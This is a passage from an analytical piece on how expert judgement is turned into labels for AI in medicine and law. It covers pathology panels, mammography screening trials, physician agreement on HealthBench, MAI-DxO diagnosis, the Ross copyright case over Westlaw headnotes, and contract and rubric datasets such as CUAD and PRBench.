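Working separately, the three panel members were unanimous on 180 of the 240 cases, and they needed four full-day meetings to settle the reference diagnoses. In one case, two of the three missed a tiny patch of invasive cancer, which the group confirmed when it met. The discussion therefore corrected an error that a majority vote would have made.

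Even so, the panel's agreement doesn't prove that it was right. Members may give way because a colleague points out something real or because the colleague is senior or more confident, and the final label is the same either way. Comparing members' own labels with the consensus doesn't help much, because they helped to make it. In Krause and colleagues' study, the specialists' scores measured how far each began from a position that all three later accepted. A different panel might have reached different labels, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as a next step.

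Atypia is also hard to label because tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, and pathologists have to draw a line somewhere. A patient mainly needs to know her risk of cancer, and Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict what happens to patients better than the other pathologists' did. In 17 cases, the panel had initially been split and its answer differed from the participants' most common answer. When the researchers used the participants' answer in those cases instead, the results barely changed, so the low agreement was not just due to an unusual panel.

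Researchers have nevertheless used such labels to build AI. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* (2019) describes a system for classifying breast biopsies that used consensus labels from three pathologists on 240 slides. Specialists still convene panels to classify difficult biopsies. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), 13 expert pathologists from Britain and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree about atypia, then discussed them in two online meetings. After the biopsies, doctors had removed more tissue from all ten patients and found it benign. This couldn't settle whether the biopsies contained atypia, because they might have removed all of it.

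For mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, researchers can now take labels from medical records instead of asking a panel to look at the scans again. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted a Norwegian scan as positive if doctors confirmed cancer soon after it, or if cancer appeared within two years. Such labels aren't available until the patient's outcome is known.

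### Waiting for interval cancers

If a radiologist suspects cancer on a mammogram, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests and can usually give an answer within weeks. If the scan looks clear, nobody takes a biopsy, and a missed cancer is found only later, such as when the woman notices a lump or has her next scan. An interval cancer is one that appears between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. It therefore takes years without a cancer appearing to confirm that a scan was clear.

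The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed women after screening, mainly to test whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI software sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

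*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth, so the trial rules out serious harm on this measure but doesn't establish a benefit.

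The first woman enrolled on 12 April 2021 and the last on 7 December 2022. The final results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months after enrolment began. By comparison, Google's ophthalmologists labelled their whole training set in eight months.

Other results favoured AI more clearly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work. But the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 came with only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these apart. The position paper argues that the benefit is real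 because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but it is an expert judgement about what those tumours would have done if nobody had found them.

The trial's figure for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, has the same weakness. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

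6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers, including any that did not need to be found.

### Are outcomes better than opinions?

Patient outcomes have a clear advantage over a panel of specialists when the event is hard to dispute. Nearly all the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study recognised invasive cancer, and a tumour that appears a year after a scan was read as clear can reveal a mistake that every radiologist made.

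Interpreting a patient's outcome still requires expert judgment. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) went back to the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, radiologists could see nothing wrong on 82 of the scans and judged 37 to be possible misses. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) relied on two radiologists to decide by consensus which of 429 Swedish interval cancers had been visible earlier. A developer who labels all such scans as cancer may be expecting a model to find something that isn't there. But the radiologists may also be wrong about what an image contains. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data, one AI model gave its highest risk score to 45% of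 the scans that preceded interval cancers, compared with 10% of scans overall.

Treatment also changes the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, which enrolled women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9%, and chose at random who would get an extra MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results for 1,315 women over 27 months. An interval cancer, a large invasive tumour or spread to the lymph nodes occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women who had the MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 who didn't. If the two groups were of equal size, that is about three women against 17, which is enough to show that these outcomes were less common with MRI but too few to estimate the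 ratio precisely.

Suppose a hospital gives every high-risk woman an MRI and later trains a new model using records of which patients developed advanced cancer. Most of the warnings will look false because doctors acted on them. The developer could count a warning as correct if the MRI found cancer, but some of those cancers might not have caused symptoms for many years, so the label would no longer mean the same thing. ScreenTrustMRI avoided this problem by not giving some high-risk women an MRI, but doctors will find that harder to justify now that the trial has shown a benefit.

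Follow-up is also incomplete. Cancer registries can track patients far better than the Nairobi clinics' telephone calls, but the two-year limit on interval cancers is a convention. If a slow-growing tumour was present on the scan but is diagnosed in the third year, the scan is still labelled healthy, and a model that flagged the tumour is counted as having raised a false alarm.

Finally, the AI system may have changed by the time patient outcomes are known. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at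 screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the highest score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, but the newer version dropped 24 of the 90 that the older one had scored highest and added 23 others.

Rerunning each new version on old scans is probably the best available solution to this problem. Larsen and colleagues didn't have to wait for outcomes because the Norwegian scans dated from 2009 to 2018. But this method can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores, which is what MASAI tested. The labels also depend partly on what the original radiologists noticed. If the new version flags a cancer that they missed and that wasn't diagnosed until more than two years later, the comparison counts the flag as an error.

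England has begun recruiting for an even larger trial, EDITH (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If enrolment takes the full three years, a two-year count of interval cancers can't be complete before late 2031, when the software that read the first scans will be at least five years old.

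## Physicians grading a chatbot's medical answers

Doctors can eventually find out whether a woman had a tumour at her screening, even if it takes two years, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a chatbot gave a good answer to a medical question. Suppose a parent writes that her child has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give. One doctor may approve of a reply that lists the right dose for each weight, while another may fail it for not asking how long the fever has lasted.

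OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on health conversations using criteria that physicians wrote. Alongside it, OpenAI published physicians' verdicts on whether particular answers met particular criteria. These verdicts show how often doctors agree about a chatbot's advice when they apply the same written standard.

### Sixty thousand verdicts

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the verdicts in February 2026. Each case pairs one chatbot answer with one criterion, and each physician marks the criterion met or not met. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and none had more than five. The physicians marked the criterion met 77% of the time, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

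These figures give a rough value for kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This kappa is modest and probably too high. The calculation treats every criterion as equally easy to meet, but answers meet some criteria much more often than others. Two physicians who ignored the answer and passed each criterion at its usual rate would agree on about 70% of cases, not 65%. Allowing for this lowers kappa to about 0.24, close to the values for the physicians who rated clinic visits in Nairobi. The calculation also counts the few cases with more than two graders as disagreements if one grader dissents, but this barely changes the result.

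Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about asking the user for more context (30.0% of cases) and referring emergencies (25.8%), and least often on whether an answer expressed the right amount of doubt (19.2%). The disagreement over emergencies is the most worrying because a wrong grade could reward a model for telling someone with chest pain to wait.

The verdicts cover only 34 criteria, which apply across many conversations. HealthBench has a total of about 48,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians may agree more on the rest, because a criterion that names a specific drug leaves less room for interpretation than one about suitable caution.

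### Missing context and medical uncertainty

A statistical model can estimate how much different factors contribute to the variation in physicians' verdicts. Differences in how strict physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Another 15.8% of the variation arises because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular answer, the criterion, and how each physician judged the two together.

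Some of this remainder must reflect real differences in quality between answers, although Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise. Their model has no term for the answer itself, so if both physicians pass one answer and fail the next, that difference also goes into the remainder.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, two graders who split have a variance of 0.5. Splits in 22.5% of cases therefore contribute about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or some 62%. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60% for disagreement over particular cases:

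| Why verdicts vary | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet a criterion better than others, and the graders agree on which | About 22% |
| Graders disagree about the particular case | About 60% |

The clearest cause of disagreement was missing or ambiguous information from the user. In a separate group process, physicians had tagged the conversations behind 8,526 of the cases by what was uncertain in them. Graders split on 28.0% of the cases tagged with this problem, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain (an odds ratio of 2.55). They split on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain.

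Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians who recognise a question as unsettled can easily agree that a good answer should acknowledge the uncertainty. When the user has left something out, physicians have to decide whether the chatbot should ask, assume the most likely situation or cover several possibilities, all of which good doctors do.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, a figure that understates the effect. If graders had disagreed on the incomplete conversations only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the disagreement rate across the 8,526 cases would have been about 13% instead of 19%, almost a third lower.

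Nobody has tested whether adding the missing information would achieve this. Adding it would also make the benchmark less realistic, because patients leave things out and a chatbot needs to notice when they do. It might be better to keep the incomplete questions and state in each criterion how much an answer may assume.

### How much disagreement is unavoidable?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", so better criteria would raise agreement only a little. They base this on the many features that failed to predict disagreement. No medical specialty differed clearly from any other. A program that used simple features, such as answer length, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than guessing. The comparable figure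 for predicting disagreement about retinal photographs was 78%.

But a poorly measured feature can still matter. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, which is a weak guide. The tags for missing information apply to whole conversations, although a missing detail may affect one criterion but not another. If a child's age is missing, for instance, graders may disagree about the dose but not about whether the reply was polite.

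The bigger gap in the data is that no physician graded the same case twice. A physician might pass an answer one day and fail it another, and the data can't separate this inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, the borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may be individual inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the case-specific variation in HealthBench, though they have no data to test this.

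The reason physicians disagree matters to anyone buying expert feedback. More graders will fix the problem if physicians mostly make random slips, but if they hold different views about good advice, a larger panel only measures which view is more common. For example, doctors who disagree about whether to send a patient to hospital may differ in how much risk they accept, and a majority vote doesn't show that the more cautious doctor is wrong.

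A small experiment could show which explanation is closer to the truth. If 100 physicians each regraded 20 cases after a few months, the 2,000 repeated verdicts would show how often physicians change their minds, to within about two percentage points. Inconsistency would account for nearly all the disagreement if that rate were near 22.5%, and almost none if it were near zero. So far, the evidence shows that disagreement is hard to predict, but not that it is unavoidable.

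HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to apply its criteria, and GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. If most disputed cases have a correct verdict, a better model could grade much more accurately than any single physician, but comparing it with one physician at a time would not show this improvement.

### When a model outscores physicians

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test built on questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and that the scoring adjusts for length. Three or more physicians adjudicated each case, which should remove some of the errors a single grader would make.

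The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal frequency. Physicians wrote their own answers for comparison, with unlimited time and internet access.

| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
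|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. But doctors had picked many of the questions because models answered them badly, which should have put models in general at a disadvantage, and GPT-5.4 still beat the physicians.

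Physicians scored 43.7 on criteria that physicians wrote partly because the test compares one doctor's answer with a rubric that several doctors adjudicated. Such a rubric can contain points that any one of them would have missed. Doctors also disagree about what matters. If two competent physicians would each include ten points in an answer but share only six, each would score 60% on the other's list. And doctors writing to colleagues leave out what a colleague already knows, whereas a chatbot tends to spell it out. Adjusting for length penalises padding but doesn't credit doctors for points they left out.

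OpenAI, which makes the models, also has long experience of what physicians reward. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that researchers turn this feedback into rubrics to guide improvements. The physicians who wrote answers for comparison were not prepared in this way.

These explanations can account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians directly compare doctors' and models' answers, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the doctors' on every criterion and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed. Because the panel judged the answers directly, the model's advantage does not depend on checklists alone.

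The results suggest that physicians can recognise a better answer than they would write themselves, at least when writing without AI. Their judgement therefore remains useful after a model writes better answers than they do, but the answers and corrections they write may lose value sooner. The Decoder reports that in tests with OpenAI's September 2024 models, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring the physicians.

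Rubrics also give a model no credit for noticing something their authors all overlooked, and it may lose points if the authors were wrong. The best score is 59, so most of the missing points are probably still real omissions. As scores approach 100, it will become harder to tell whether a lost point reflects a model's mistake or an error in the rubric.

### Cases with a known diagnosis

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking questions whose answers doctors have already established. Microsoft did this for MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model to work through a case as a panel of doctors might. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each published with its final diagnosis, into simulated consultations.

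The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. A third, the Judge, compares the system's diagnosis with the published one. The Judge accepts different wording and small omissions if the patient's care would stay largely the same.

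One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, running without MAI-DxO, flagged possible antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes, generated a question about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

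Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

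This method needs far less new expert judgement than HealthBench, because one published diagnosis can test any number of models. Checking the result is also easier. Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 112 of the diagnoses the Judge had scored, and the physicians disagreed with the Judge on only five. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for those from human doctors. Comparing a diagnosis with a known answer evidently leads to less disagreement than deciding whether a reply was cautious enough.

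The simulation still relies on some judgement, because doctors and models often ordered tests that the original hospital had never done, and the Gatekeeper made up plausible results for them. Replying that a result was unavailable would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but they had no way to check the invented results against the patient.

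The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, all 21 participants were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to specialists. They couldn't consult colleagues or look anything up, since a search might have turned up the published case. Allowing references in the later study raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points. A hospital team might well score higher still, but Microsoft didn't test one.

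The complex cases also all have a known diagnosis, because journals publish puzzles that someone eventually solved. They include no healthy patients and nobody whose symptoms went away unexplained. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone could do well on such cases but cause a lot of needless testing in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they still test diagnosis in a simulation and don't measure what happens to patients. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

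### Errors on paper and patients on the phone

OpenAI and Penda Health had already tested AI Consult, a tool that checks the patient record during a visit, with real patients in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes the study, which used physicians' ratings and follow-up calls. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the other clinicians, it ran silently and recorded what it would have advised. The physicians who rated the visits didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

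When clinicians had AI Consult, the raters found 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% during the first month, when clinicians often ignored the tool's red alerts. Penda then coached them and told each one how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%.

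This coaching makes the ratings harder to interpret. AI Consult's feedback and the ratings were both based only on the written record, so fuller notes alone could improve both. The largest improvement was in history-taking, which depends most on what the clinician writes down. But raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which better note-taking is less likely to explain.

AI Consult's warnings also matched the raters' judgments only loosely. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was red and 34% of those where it was green. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour.

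Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Such calls could hardly have confirmed the raters' findings. Raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits, yet about 96% of patients recovered, so most of those errors can't have stopped anyone from getting better within eight days. If every patient who failed to recover had suffered from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7% of such errors, the failure rate would fall from 4.3% to about 3.8%, which is what the study found. This is the largest benefit consistent with the ratings, and some 15,000 answered calls were too few to distinguish it reliably from chance.

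Harmful advice raises the same difficulty. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a similar tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. In that study, 99% of the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% of visits involved an actively harmful recommendation. Clinicians followed that advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

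The reviewers may still have been right to call the advice harmful, because they were judging a risk. If a bad prescription injures one patient in 200, a clinic that gives it to 100 patients has about a 60% chance of injuring nobody. If nobody were injured, a developer who relied only on outcomes would probably label all 100 prescriptions as safe.

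## Lawyers' notes and checklists as training and test data

Penda had to recruit physicians to judge its clinic visits because nobody had recorded such judgements before. Legal publishers have paid lawyers to record judgements about court decisions since the nineteenth century, but the publishers own the results. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to train a legal search tool, used some of them without a licence, and the lawsuit that followed has lasted more than six years.

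### Westlaw's headnotes

A court's decision may run to dozens of pages and settle several points of law. Editors at Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, write a headnote for each important point. A headnote is a short summary of the rule, linked to the passage it came from. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), an appeal court's opinion, says editors are instructed to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's wording, but to make each one understandable to someone who hasn't read the decision. Westlaw employs hundreds of lawyers to do this and similar work, according to *Westlaw and AI* (Patry, 2025), and has over 28 million headnotes.

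Ross's founders, three computer science students from Toronto, wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain English and get back the passages that answered it. They had about ten million court decisions, which are free of copyright, but they also needed examples of which passages answer which questions. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, so Ross hired LegalEase Solutions. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, and the drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant.

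The drafters based thousands of the questions on headnotes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware compared one of these questions with its source headnote. The headnote defines an original work, for copyright purposes, as one that its author created independently and with some minimal creativity. The memo's question asks, in almost the same words, whether originality means this. The court decision underlying both uses a longer sentence that contrasts independent creation with copying from other works.

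Many of the labels also came from Westlaw, because the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. A Westlaw editor had already used legal judgement to decide what rule the case established and where the court stated it, and LegalEase turned those decisions into training examples.

### Who owns a summary of the law?

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in September 2023 that a jury should hear the case, then postponed the trial two days before it was due to start. In February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Fair use is the US legal rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

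Ross first argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright because editors stay so close to the court's wording, which belongs to the public. Judge Bibas had some sympathy for this in 2023, when he thought protection depended on how much a headnote overlapped with the decision, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. The ABA Journal quotes him comparing the editor to a sculptor, who owns no copyright in a block of marble but can own one in the statue, because choosing what to cut away is creative. Patry, who has worked with Westlaw's editors on his own legal treatises, agrees that collections of headnotes are original but questions whether every headnote is.

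Ross also argued that it had used the headnotes only in training, that its customers saw only quotations from court decisions, and that it had taken very little, just 0.076% of Westlaw's headnotes (ROSS Intelligence, 2025). That is still about 21,000 headnotes, nearly one for each memo. The ruling covers only about a tenth of them, and Judge Bibas left the rest for trial.

Thomson Reuters replied that Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free decisions it already had. It also argued that Ross used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law, and advertised its product as a replacement for Westlaw. Judge Bibas agreed and found that the copying harmed both Westlaw's existing business and a potential market for licensing its content as training data.

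The appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. It was the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the judges' reasoning. They thought that using headnotes for training was "minimally transformative, at best", because the finished product did the same job as Westlaw. They gave little weight to the small share Ross had taken, since each headnote is a complete work. They said that "ease is not a justification for copying" in response to the argument that headnotes had made the memos easier to write.

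Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on 2 December to rehear the case and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it. The Supreme Court accepts few such requests. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation.

The ruling may not reach far beyond companies like Ross. Ross's tool generated no text, and Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, calls the technology "a decidedly niche application". A general-purpose chatbot trained on some headnotes among trillions of words competes with Westlaw much less directly. A developer that sells a legal research product is in a weaker legal position.

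Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a developer can still hire lawyers to read the decisions and write their own questions. Doing this might not have cost Ross much more. If starting from a headnote saved a drafter ten minutes per memo, writing 25,000 memos without headnotes would have taken about 4,200 more hours. That would cost about $540,000 at the $130 an hour that developers now pay Mercor for expert work.

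### What stays in the client's file

Headnotes record what courts decided. What lawyers advised is in their firms' files, and two rules keep most of it there.

The duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, whether or not it is secret. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent to reveal this information, except in a few cases, such as to prevent a death. The duty continues after the case ends. In 2024 the association advised that lawyers need informed consent before putting a client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard sentence in the firm's terms of business is not enough.

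Attorney–client privilege is narrower than a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. It lets a client refuse to disclose, even to a court, what she and her lawyer said when she sought legal advice. Sharing the conversation with an outsider can destroy the privilege. A firm that sold its files to an AI developer could breach its duty of confidentiality and give the client's opponents grounds to demand the same documents.

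Removing names does little to protect confidentiality. The price, dates and industry can identify a merger, and the lawyer's advice may make no sense without those details. Clients could consent, but they would take on a risk and get little in return. Hiring former partners, as Mercor does with former bankers, only partly solves the problem, because lawyers still owe their clients confidentiality after leaving a firm.

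A firm can use its own files more freely to build a tool for its own lawyers. But it may still have to keep one client's documents away from lawyers who act for a competitor, and a model trained on all the files could reveal that client's information to them.

### Labelling public contracts

Contracts are mostly private too, but US companies with publicly traded shares must file their important ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them. In 2021 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues used these filings to build CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset. It has 510 contracts with more than 13,000 labels, which mark 41 kinds of clause that a lawyer would look for when reviewing a contract. One kind limits how much a party can owe if something goes wrong, and another restricts a party's right to transfer the contract.

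Law students did much of the labelling after 70 to 100 hours of training, and experienced lawyers checked the results. The researchers valued the work at over $2 million. They reckoned that people had reviewed each of the 9,283 pages at least four times, that each review took five to ten minutes, and that an hour of the work was worth $500. Taking the middle of that range:

9,283 pages × 4 reviews × 7.5 minutes ≈ 4,640 hours

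4,640 hours × $500 ≈ $2.3 million

This is about $180 per label, but the rate of $500 an hour is closer to what a law firm charges clients than to what students earn. At $130 an hour, the same work would cost about $600,000.

CUAD's labels show where a clause is, but not whether a lawyer should have let her client agree to it or what the other side's first draft said. Companies file the contracts that matter most to their business, so CUAD also contains few of the leases and small supply agreements that make up much of a lawyer's ordinary work.

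### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Developers can test legal advice itself by asking lawyers to write the client's questions. Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors, did this in November 2025 with *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 500 tasks in law and 600 in finance, based on questions that they or their clients might ask. All the lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. About 47% of the legal questions are the kind that someone without legal training would ask.

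Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, for a total of 19,356. A second expert reviewed and edited the author's work. Each criterion should test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. Authors weighted each criterion from −10 to +10, excluding zero, by choosing one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level. For instance, criteria worth 8 to 10 points are essential to an adequate answer, while those worth 1 to 3 are optional improvements. Negative weights penalise faults in the same way.

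Once a model grader has applied the rubric, the score is a fraction:

score = total weight of all criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

Suppose a homeowner asks whether she can still sue a builder whose roof repair began to leak four years after he finished it. She doesn't mention where she lives. A chatbot replies that deadlines vary by state, but that four years is usually soon enough and she can take her time. It also advises her to look for a warranty in the contract and to photograph the damage. An invented rubric for this question might give the following result:

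| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the deadline for suing depends on the state | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that in some states the time may run from when she discovered the leak | +8 | No | 0 |
| Asks which state she lives in | +6 | No | 0 |
| Advises her to check the contract for a warranty | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Suggests photographing the damage | +2 | Yes | 2 |
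| Tells her that there is no hurry | −9 | Yes | −9 |
| Discusses criminal charges against the builder | −2 | No | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 31 possible points, a score of 0.26. Its reassurance about time could make her lose the case. Without that reassurance, it would earn 17 points and score 0.55.

The score also depends on how the author words a criterion. The lawyer could have turned the sixth one round and given nine points to an answer that avoids telling the homeowner there is no hurry. The chatbot would then earn 17 points out of 40, or 0.43, for the same answer and the same mistake. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also calculate a second score, which measures how far an answer lies between the lowest and highest totals possible:

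original wording: (8 + 11) / (31 + 11) ≈ 0.45

reversed wording: (17 + 2) / (40 + 2) ≈ 0.45

They use this version to compare models on particular kinds of criteria, such as legal accuracy, but use the simpler version for their headline results. In those results, the best model scored 0.50 on all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half. The models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The measurements of how well experts agreed are still informative, because they concern the lawyers and finance experts as much as the models.

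### Valid criteria, disputed grades

Once the rubrics were finished, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written the tasks whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. These experts approved 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts used the rubrics to grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.589.

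Part of the gap comes from comparing two different measures. If answers meet about half the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 means that the experts gave the same verdict about 79% of the time:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.589) ≈ 0.79

The 93.9% approval rate can't be turned into a useful kappa. The writers had in effect approved every criterion by writing it. A reviewer who approved 93.9% of the criteria at random would therefore agree with the writers as often as a careful reviewer did, and kappa would be zero in either case.

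The rest of the gap arises because lawyers can approve a criterion more easily than they can apply it. Two lawyers can agree that an answer should not tell the homeowner there is no hurry, but if the chatbot had written only that four years is "usually soon enough", one might think it had told her just that, while the other might think "usually" was warning enough. This one disagreement would move the score from 0.26 to 0.55. Such differences tend to average out over hundreds of tasks, but they matter more when developers use each answer's score as a training reward.

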